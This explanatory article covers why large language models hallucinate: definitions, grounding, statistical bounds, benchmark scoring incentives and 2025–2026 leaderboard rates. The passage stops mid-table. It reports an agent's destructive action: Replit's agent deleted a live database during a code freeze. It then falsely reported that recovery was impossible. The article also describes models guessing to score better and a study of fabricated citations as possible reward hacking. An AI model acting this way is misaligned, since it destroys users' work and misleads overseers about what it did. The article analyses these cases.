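# Could hallucination in large language models become catastrophic, and is lack of physical grounding the cause?

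## What do hallucination, grounding and catastrophe mean here?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and be helpful. Chatbots like ChatGPT run on these models. The models sometimes state falsehoods in the same fluent, confident prose as truths, which researchers call hallucination. When the models only produced text, a hallucination was a false sentence that a person might or might not rely on. Many models now also run commands, edit files and steer robots, so a false statement can lead to an action, and some people fear that such an action could be disastrous. A common explanation for hallucination is that the models have no body or senses, and so no contact with the things they write about.

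If a chatbot falsely tells a user that a folder exists, the user looks for it and loses a minute. The same falsehood led to lost files in July 2025, when a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google tool that lets a language model run commands on the user's own machine. Gupta asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new folder inside it. The model's command to create the new folder failed. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the model then tried to move the files as if the new folder existed. On Windows, moving a file to a destination that does not exist renames the file instead. Each file therefore took the same new name and overwrote the one before, until only the last was left.

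### How training works, and what an agent adds

Training starts with an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. The network represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the tokens so far to estimate the probability of each possible next token. The training program compares this estimate with the actual next token, then adjusts the network's parameters, the strengths of its internal connections, to make that token a little more probable in that context. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that words used in similar contexts end up with vectors that are close together, so the distances between vectors come to reflect similarities of meaning.

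This first stage is pre-training. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. It produces a base model, which continues text well but is not yet very useful. Developers then refine the model in a second stage, post-training. They train it on chosen examples, reward answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, reward answers that a program can check (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards).

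Pre-training contains no step that tests whether a sentence is true. The Caltech computer scientist Anima Anandkumar, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations*, says, "Models are incentivized to produce plausible text, rather than factual text." This describes pre-training better than the second stage, which rewards correct answers where they can be checked. True sentences also tend to be probable, which is why models get so much right. Falsehoods survive both stages partly for statistical reasons, and there is a theory of why.

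An agent is a model that takes a sequence of actions through software tools or a robot, instead of only writing answers for a person to read. The surrounding software, called scaffolding, runs each command the model writes and adds the result, such as a list of files or an error message, to the model's input as text. The model then writes its next command based on everything in that input.

This feedback gives an agent chances to correct itself that a chatbot answering from memory lacks. Gemini CLI could have listed the contents of the folder after trying to create the new one, which programmers call a read-after-write check, but Gupta's analysis found that it never did. Without the check, every later step relied on one false assumption made early in the sequence.

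### What counts as a hallucination

Most uses of the word "hallucination" fit a broad definition: a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. This excludes guesses that the model labels as guesses and the response "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. The difficult part of the definition is "false or unsupported", because researchers disagree about what a statement should be checked against.

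*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the disagreement back to machine translation, where researchers used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then used it for any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which can't be verified from the source. Later, as models answered more questions without a source document, the word came to mean fluent text that is wrong about the world.

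There are two standards, faithfulness to a supplied source and accuracy about the world, and the same sentence can meet one and fail the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a user supplies a text that gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. The answer is correct, but it is a hallucination by the first standard because it contradicts the text. In a similar example from Liu and colleagues, the supplied passage puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that a fictional character has no real address. A summarisation researcher could mark that reply as a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering would accept it.

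The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination have also changed meaning. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), a set of tests called HalluLens redefined them. "Intrinsic" now covers answers that the information supplied with the question does not support, and "extrinsic" covers answers without support in the training data that the model should have seen. A reported rate of extrinsic hallucination may therefore use either the older definition or the newer one. Some researchers also separate factuality from hallucination. In their view, judging factuality requires an outside authority on the truth, while judging hallucination only requires comparing the answer with the evidence that the model was supposed to use.

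Liu and colleagues try to settle this by including the standard explicitly in the definition. An evaluator must first specify a reference world, which is whatever counts as true for the task. This could be a document, a database, a web page, or the real world as recorded in authoritative sources. They must also specify how much of that world the model can see, and a conflict policy that determines which source to follow when two disagree. Let *x* be the input, *y* the model's output and *C(y)* the set of factual claims in *y*. The reference world and conflict policy together give a function *T(x, c)*, which labels each claim *c* as true, false or unknown. The output *y* contains a hallucination if and only if *T(x, c)* = false for at least one claim *c* in *C(y)*.

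In the Holmes example, the model's reply is false, and therefore a hallucination, if the passage is the reference world and overrides everything else, but it is true if the reference is the real world. This definition is stricter than the broad one in one respect, because it does not count claims that come out as "unknown". One of their examples is an invented population figure for Freedonia, the fictional country of a Marx Brothers film, which the broad definition would count as a hallucination because nothing supports it.

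The scheme also helps with a complaint about the word "hallucination". Mike Caulfield, a specialist in online verification quoted on programmer Simon Willison's weblog about language models, now finds the term "nearly worthless". Caulfield argues that it used to refer to claims made up out of nothing, but people now apply it to any mistake or imperfect summary. In Caulfield's example, Google's AI search sometimes misidentified a photograph because it accurately summarized web pages that were wrong.

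Willison had met the same objection in December 2024, after calling a Google search summary a hallucination. The summary presented *Encanto 2*, a sequel that did not exist, as a real film with directors and a release date. Readers pointed out that the model had faithfully summarised a page from a fan-fiction site. Willison agreed that the model had not hallucinated in the classic sense, but maintained that the search system as a whole had still made a false statement about the world. Both sides are right relative to their own reference world, which was the source page for the readers and the real world for Willison. The distinction matters in practice because an invented fact and a badly chosen source need different fixes.

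Other critics object to "hallucination" on psychological grounds, because in people it means a false perception, and a model that works only on text perceives nothing. The usual alternative is "confabulation", which means coherent fabricated material that fills a gap. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported an exchange of letters in which Thornton called references to nonexistent papers a clear example of confabulation, and Brender agreed that "hallucination" was stigmatising and should be dropped. "Confabulation" is probably the better description, but "hallucination" is the more common term in both research papers and newspapers.

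The definition widens again for agents, since they can err without asserting anything. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, defines agent hallucinations very broadly as "fictitious or erroneous operations". *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for agents, counts actions that are unfaithful to the agent's instructions, the record of its past actions, or its observations. Liu and colleagues use a narrower definition. In their example, someone tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form whose only buttons read "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". An agent that tries to click "Submit" is hallucinating, because its action presupposes a button that is not there. An agent that reads the page correctly can still choose a poor action, which is a planning error, or ignore its orders, which is a failure to follow instructions.

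An accident from July 2025 could be classified differently under the two definitions. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live company database. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that restoring the database to its earlier state would not work. On the *MIRAGE-Bench* definition, the deletion itself could count as a hallucination because it went against instructions. On the tighter definition, the deletion looks like a failure to follow instructions, and only the statement about recovery is clearly a hallucination. The tighter definition is more useful for studying what causes hallucinations, because giving a model a more accurate picture of its surroundings may do nothing to make it follow instructions.

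### The senses of grounding

Anandkumar told Communications of the ACM that "one of the biggest problems with these models is that they lack physical grounding." A language model can supply plenty of theory about tennis but cannot play it. Engineers also call an answer grounded when it is based on documents, a sense that involves nothing physical. Coelho Mollo and Millière found five notions of grounding in the literature and complain that people often conflate them. The table illustrates these five with the word "dog" and adds the engineers' sense.

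| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state, and the thing in the world that it is about | "Dog" and an actual dog |
| Sensorimotor | A concept, and perceptions or movements represented in the same system | "Dog" and a mental image of a dog |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog" with "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understandings of what they are saying to each other | Both take "dog" in the same sense |
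| Epistemic | Words, and information in a store of knowledge | "Dog" and a database of facts about dogs |
| Document | A model's answer, and the sources it retrieved or received | Advice on dogs that a supplied veterinary guide supports |

Document grounding is close to epistemic grounding, the category in which Coelho Mollo and Millière place models that look things up in external databases. The standard technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the web or a private collection for relevant passages and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. The model's parameters don't change. The answer can only be as good as the passages, as the *Encanto* summary showed.

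Referential and sensorimotor grounding are the easiest kinds to confuse. Sensorimotor grounding links a concept to a stored perception inside the same system, whereas referential grounding links the system to the world. Philosophers worry about referential grounding because of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a system can mean anything without an outside interpreter. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for solving it.

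The meaning of "models hallucinate because they lack grounding" therefore depends on the sense of "grounding". If grounding means support from documents, the sentence is nearly a tautology, because summarisation researchers used "hallucination" to mean an answer that its source does not support. If it means having senses and a body, the sentence makes a causal claim that experiments could show to be wrong. If it means that a model's words refer to things in the world, it is hard to see how a lack of grounding could explain falsehood. The statement that Google was founded in 2001 has to be about Google before it can be false about Google. What a model's words mean and how often its statements are true are separate questions, and answering one may not answer the other.

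### Catastrophe, and "catastrophic failure"

After the two accidents of July 2025, the Gemini agent wrote that it had failed its user "completely and catastrophically", and Replit's agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". These apologies are model output like any other, and poor evidence of the size of a loss. Replit's agent also wrote that it had destroyed months of work, but Lemkin then recovered the data by hand. He told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge such a statement next time.

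In discussions of AI risk, "catastrophe" should mean something much worse, namely harm on the scale of mass death or lasting, large-scale damage to society. The European Union's AI Act uses a related but looser phrase, "risks of large-scale harm", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes in a footnote. Size and permanence both matter. Gupta's files were permanently lost, but they belonged to one person and came from a test. The Replit database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, a serious matter for a business, but the records were recovered. An outage that stopped card payments across a continent for an afternoon would be far larger than either incident, but it would still not be a catastrophe if payments resumed and nobody died as a result. Neither agent came close to causing a catastrophe, but that doesn't mean the same kind of error would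 be harmless in a system that controlled something more dangerous than files.

How bad such errors can get and what causes them are separate questions that need different evidence, as the Gemini accident shows. The cause was a false assumption about a folder and the lack of a check that would have exposed it. The extent of the damage depended on a Windows command that overwrites files without warning, permission to run it, and whether anyone had kept a copy. Someone could therefore be right that a lack of senses makes models err but wrong that the errors threaten society, or the reverse.

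## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from China, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports this example and offers a statistical explanation for such answers. Nature published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

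"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pre-training would lead a model to produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Post-training could remove them, but developers judge their models by tests on which a guess scores better than "I don't know". The argument about pre-training is a mathematical proof, while the one about tests depends on how developers respond to incentives, which is harder to check.

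### Writing a true sentence and recognising one

A language model would never state a falsehood if it answered everything with "I don't know" or only copied out random passages from an error-free training set. But pre-training is meant to produce a model that gives every possible text roughly the probability it has in the source of the training data, and neither of these models does that. A model that matched the source exactly would also make no errors, but it would need an impossible amount of text to learn from. The proof concerns models that have learned from a large but finite amount.

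Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a task that looks easier, which is judging whether a given text is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the same source as the training data, and the other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above a threshold, the text counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. The threshold is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Theorem 1 connects the model's score on this test to how often it writes falsehoods:

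err ≥ 2 × m − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- **m** is the misclassification rate, the share of test items that the model labels wrongly.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid texts divided by the number of plausible errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- **δ** is a calibration term. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold, and add up those probabilities. δ is the gap between this total and the total probability of the same texts in the training source.

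The proof has two cases, one for each mistake a model can make on the test. In the first, the model accepts an error as valid. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so the error adds at least twice as much to err as to m. In the second, the model rejects true statements because it gives them too little probability. If δ is small, the texts below the threshold have about the same total probability in the model as in the source. The model gives each of these texts so little probability that the true ones together get at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the total must fall on false ones.

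Suppose, for example, that the training data never give a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies them all as false. This is correct for the 364 false dates but wrong for the true one, and the true date makes up half the test, so m = 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ = 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

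The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, which favors the models, since real training text contains many. It holds for any model but is informative only when δ is small. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A small δ requires only a weak form of calibration, at a single threshold, and pre-training tends to produce it. If a model gave its high-probability texts too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training would normally have made that adjustment already. Consistent with this, OpenAI's own measurements on multiple-choice questions showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

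The calibration term is also why the theorem's bound doesn't constrain a model that always says "I don't know". If the training source gives a date half the time and "I don't know" the other half, such a model has δ = 1/2, which is large enough to cancel the bound.

### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely misspell words, even though the theorem covers every sort of error. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains why with photographs of pets. With enough labelled photographs, software can learn to distinguish cats from dogs, but it could never learn to predict a pet's birthday from its photograph, because there is no pattern to find. Spelling does have patterns, so m is low for spelling but high for any birthday that the training data leave out.

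Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts without a pattern, the hallucination rate after pre-training should be at least about as high as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because almost all of them appear many times in the training data.

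Counting the facts that appear only once is a way to estimate how many are missing, an idea that comes from Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be a new species. In the same way, the number of birthdays that appear once in the training data indicates how many don't appear at all. A model could remember every birthday in its training data and still have this error rate, because it would be guessing the missing ones.

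The 20% is approximate. Let *s* be the share of facts that appear once and *N* the number of training examples. With at least 99% probability, the error rate is at least

*s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For birthdays, 2/364 is about half a percentage point. The next term is about 12 points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. The guaranteed 20% therefore drops to about 8% in the first case and 19% in the second, before subtracting δ. The result also assumes that people ask about each fact in proportion to how often it comes up in training. It extends Kalai and Vempala (2023), *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which did not allow for questions or for abstaining. The attraction of such results, according to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), is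 that simple counts of the training data can give an estimate of hallucination, as long as the model is well calibrated.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts appeared in the training data. They first used very simple models that predict each item in a film record (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year) from the item before it. As the share of training records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The false share stayed lower than the once-only share because miscalibration also rose. They then trained four small neural language models on invented biographies. Repeating a few training examples many times made a model overconfident about those examples and cut hallucination by about 40% in the best case, but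 by only 8–10% in the two GPT-2 models. These models are tiny by current standards, but the results support the prediction that worse calibration can mean fewer falsehoods.

Invented references are harder to explain by how rarely a title appears. Authors advertise their papers, so most titles appear many times online, yet models are notorious for making up citations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Letter counting is a clearer example of errors caused by a poor model. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D. The share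 of facts that appear only once therefore sets a minimum for one type of error, and other causes can produce more errors.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

These bounds apply to base models, but a finished chatbot has also gone through post-training. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero. Developers can train a model to say "I don't know", which makes it badly calibrated in the theorem's sense but more honest.

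The tests developers use to measure progress encourage models to guess. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses "10 September" and no chance if it admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions an abstention could still rank below a fair answer with factual errors. On SWE-bench, which asks models to repair software, a broken repair and an admission of uncertainty both get zero.

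*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same gap in four older tests and distinguishes multiple-choice questions from open ones. A random guess on a multiple-choice test has a decent chance of earning a point, so the pressure to guess is strong. On open questions, a blind guess gains almost nothing, but it is never penalized.

Choosing a language model by accuracy alone can mean choosing the one that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and its GPT-5-mini got 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, more than three times GPT-5-mini's 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most questions. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones gives −56 for o4-mini and −5 for GPT-5-mini, out of a possible 100.

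Showing that such scores cause hallucination is harder. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in post-trained models, but not in base models. We would expect these results if training had rewarded answers for merely looking well sourced. However, the increase was not concentrated on the questions where Naboulsi had predicted the strongest incentive to fabricate, and models might also produce citations on request simply because they had learned to follow instructions. Naboulsi's verdict on whether reward is the cause is "possibly, but not proven". A proper test would change the reward during training and measure whether the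 rate of fabrication changed too.

### Stating the cost of an error

School exams have traditionally discouraged guessing by taking points off for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If *L* is 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from a guess, so it should abstain. Under plain accuracy scoring, which has no penalty, it would expect 0.6 points from the same guess and get 0 for abstaining.

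No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each made up a different wrong answer. They remark that inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than hallucinating how much weight an elevator can carry. They therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. The model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. They want developers to add these rules to the main tests, since separate tests for hallucination rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers care about.

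This was tested on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to see which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. In this method, the model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The table gives average points per question without and with the method.

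| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

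The first two columns of scores differ only by the points lost to errors, so subtracting one from the other gives the error rates. The method cut GPT-5's errors from about 44% of questions to 14%, and Gemini's from 28% to 9%. But it lowered plain accuracy for all four models, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the rule, the method improved every score.

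The accuracy gains of one or two points under a stated rule are less impressive than they look because they come from a different method. When errors carried no penalty, the questions included an instruction never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the agreement check with a prompt to choose the better of the two answers. The results with penalties are stronger evidence. Stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 without any double-checking. But the models were still far too confident. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the agreement check, so they would have done better to refuse every question.

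The experiment shows which scoring rules would favour a more cautious model. It involved no training, so it can't show that adopting these rules would make models more honest. People also rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot something. A model that handles stated penalties well would still have to work out that a question about an elevator calls for more caution than one about an acronym.

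### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers and news articles have described hallucination as inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of base models. They offer a fair counterexample: a system that answers using a database and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. But such a system would answer very little, and it is more useful to ask what each proof of inevitability has to assume.

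*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument and makes no assumption about calibration. The proof numbers every language model from 0 and does the same for every possible question. It defines the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question, and a variation on the argument makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

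The "correct" answers in this proof are defined to differ from the models' answers, and there is no reason to think that facts about the world follow this pattern. The result matters more for problems that need more computation than a model can perform. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem doesn't apply to models that get outside information, for example from a search engine.

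Being wrong about infinitely many questions may not matter in practice either. A model that failed only on questions more than a million words long would fail on infinitely many, and hardly anyone would notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes. This is compatible with the theorem of Xu and colleagues. The proof doesn't show how to get such data, but it does mean that the errors people see must come from the data or the algorithms, not from the limit that the diagonal argument establishes.

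Working in the framework of Kalai and Vempala, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model that produces statements that weren't in its training data, which they call innovation, will very probably hallucinate even if it gives up calibration. Their proof assumes that true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible statements, and that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can write a correct sum that it has never seen.

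| Result | Main assumption | How a model can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues, Theorem 1 | The model is calibrated | Abstain more often than the training text does |
| Das and Srivastava | The model produces unseen statements, all equally likely to be true | Repeat only what was in the training data, or stick to facts that follow a rule |
| Xu and colleagues | The model eventually answers, and the truth can be any computable function | Never answer, or use outside information |

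Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, object that abstaining is not a real solution. They blame the architecture of language models and its lack of grounding in the world, and argue that a model has no internal way to tell when it should decline to answer. GPT-5-mini's results on the SimpleQA benchmark suggest otherwise. Without instructions to guess, the model answered about 37% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When told to guess, it answered nearly all of them, but its correct answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions. It was therefore right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, assuming its other answers stayed about as accurate. Its abstentions were far from perfect, but it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

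None of these proofs involves a body or senses. They treat a model's outputs as items in a set, some valid and some not, and Kalai and colleagues note that the items could include images as well as words. Cameras would not help a robot answer a question about a stranger's birthday. A person couldn't answer it either, but most people would admit that. The proofs don't show that a lack of senses is harmless, however. The misclassification rate *m* can be high for many reasons, and for claims about how objects balance or break, one reason could be that the model has never handled an object.

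## Do newer and larger models hallucinate less?

Newer language models answer more factual questions correctly than older ones. But when they can't answer correctly, some of the best still give a false answer more than half the time instead of declining to answer. Headlines about hallucination tend to merge how many questions a model can answer with how often it guesses when it can't, though a model can improve greatly on the first without improving on the second.

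Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, reports the two separately in a test called AA-Omniscience. The current version asks 3,000 questions about business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. According to the company's account of its methods, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models must write their own answers and may not use search or other tools, so the test measures what they can recall. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The leaderboard page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives this definition of the other quantity:

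hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is easy to misread. A model with 60% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate gets 60 out of 100 questions right and gives false answers to half of the other 40. That is 20 false answers per 100 questions, not 50. In general, the share of all questions with a false answer is (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

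The hallucination rate counts both wrong guesses and false claims that a model learned in training and gives with high confidence. Artificial Analysis's description of the rate as a model's tendency to guess when it lacks the answer is therefore slightly too simple.

### The rates in autumn 2026

The table shows results from the leaderboard and from two Artificial Analysis articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers.

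| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | False answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | between 65% and 79% | 59% | between 12% and 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Some of these figures follow from a third measure, the net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Fable 5.2 has 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is about 57% of the 21% it did not answer correctly. The same arithmetic gives Opus 5.5's accuracy from its net score of 48 and its rate of 50%. GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so its accuracy must be between those of the two Claude models.

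Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are also first and second on the company's Intelligence Index, which averages nine tests, including coding, scientific research and office work. Carbon is close behind them on the index but guesses far less often. Argon ranks lower and guesses least of the five. General capability therefore doesn't determine how often a model guesses.

Which of these models is the most reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer gains, Fable 5.2 is well ahead, with a net score of 67 to Carbon's 54. If a wrong answer loses three times as many, the two score about the same. If it loses nine times as many, Fable 5.2 would score about −29, Carbon about 16 and Argon about 29. This assumes that the models would give the same answers whatever the penalty, although they might guess less if the question stated it.

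Developers also publish hallucination rates, and these can differ widely from other measurements. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI revised to 2% later the same day. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model. Figures this far apart must measure different things, and a rate means little unless the reader knows which questions it covers and what it is a percentage of.

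### A year of newer models

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero. The other 36 gave at least as many false answers as correct ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 13. By September 2026 the top score on the first version of the test was 44, according to a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis.

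Developers reached scores in the forties in two ways. GPT-6 Astra answered more questions correctly, getting 63% right at maximum effort, but its hallucination rate was 51%. Google's Argon mostly guessed less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put its accuracy at only 50%, five points lower than that of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its hallucination rate was 15%. The two models had almost the same net score, 43 for Astra and 42 for Argon, but Astra gave false answers to about 19% of all questions and Argon to about 7.5%.

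Google's models had guessed a lot before that. Gemini 3 Pro led the first leaderboard mainly because it was accurate. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that its successor's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower, and the rate fell again with Argon. Greater knowledge can't explain this large, quick decline, because Argon's accuracy fell slightly.

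Some newer models have had higher hallucination rates than their predecessors. Carbon came out four weeks after Argon, and its accuracy was ten percentage points higher, but its hallucination rate was 11% instead of 4%. It gave false answers to about 5% of all questions, roughly twice Argon's share. The hallucination rate also rose from 50% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the newer model scored five points higher on the Intelligence Index. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have given fewer false answers overall, if its accuracy rose enough to offset the extra guessing.

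Rates from the two versions of the test aren't directly comparable. Argon's rate was 15% on the old version and 4% on the new one a month later. Between the two, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or wrong. A mistake in the answer key can cause a correct answer to be counted as a hallucination, so the revisions may account for part of Argon's drop. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, going from 51% to 50%.

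### Larger models

Newer models are not always larger, and the effect of size is harder to isolate. OpenAI sells Sol as a cheaper model alongside Astra, so Sol is the smaller one if price is a rough guide to size. GPT-6.2 Sol's hallucination rate was 55%, four points below GPT-6.2 Astra's. In the September results, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was 54%, three points above GPT-6 Astra's. These differences are small and in opposite directions, so they give no evidence that larger models guess less.

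Some of the lowest rates belong to tiny models. LFM3-1.7B is third on the current leaderboard, behind two Google models, with a rate of 8%. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the September leaderboard, at 1%. Judging by their names, both models have between one and two billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone.

Kalai and colleagues help to explain this with the example of a small model that has learned no Māori, which can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in that language. A model that has learned some has to work out whether it has learned enough to answer, which is harder. They also argue that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate, so a model doesn't have to be large to identify its limits.

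However, a program could get a hallucination rate of 0% by always abstaining. Argon's 4% is impressive because Argon also answered nearly half the questions correctly.

### What abstaining changes

The effect of abstaining is clearest in a comparison of two small OpenAI models from 2025, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, because they answered about the same share of questions correctly. The SimpleQA results below come from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 and differ slightly from the ones given earlier. OpenAI tested GPT-5-mini in its reasoning mode.

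| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

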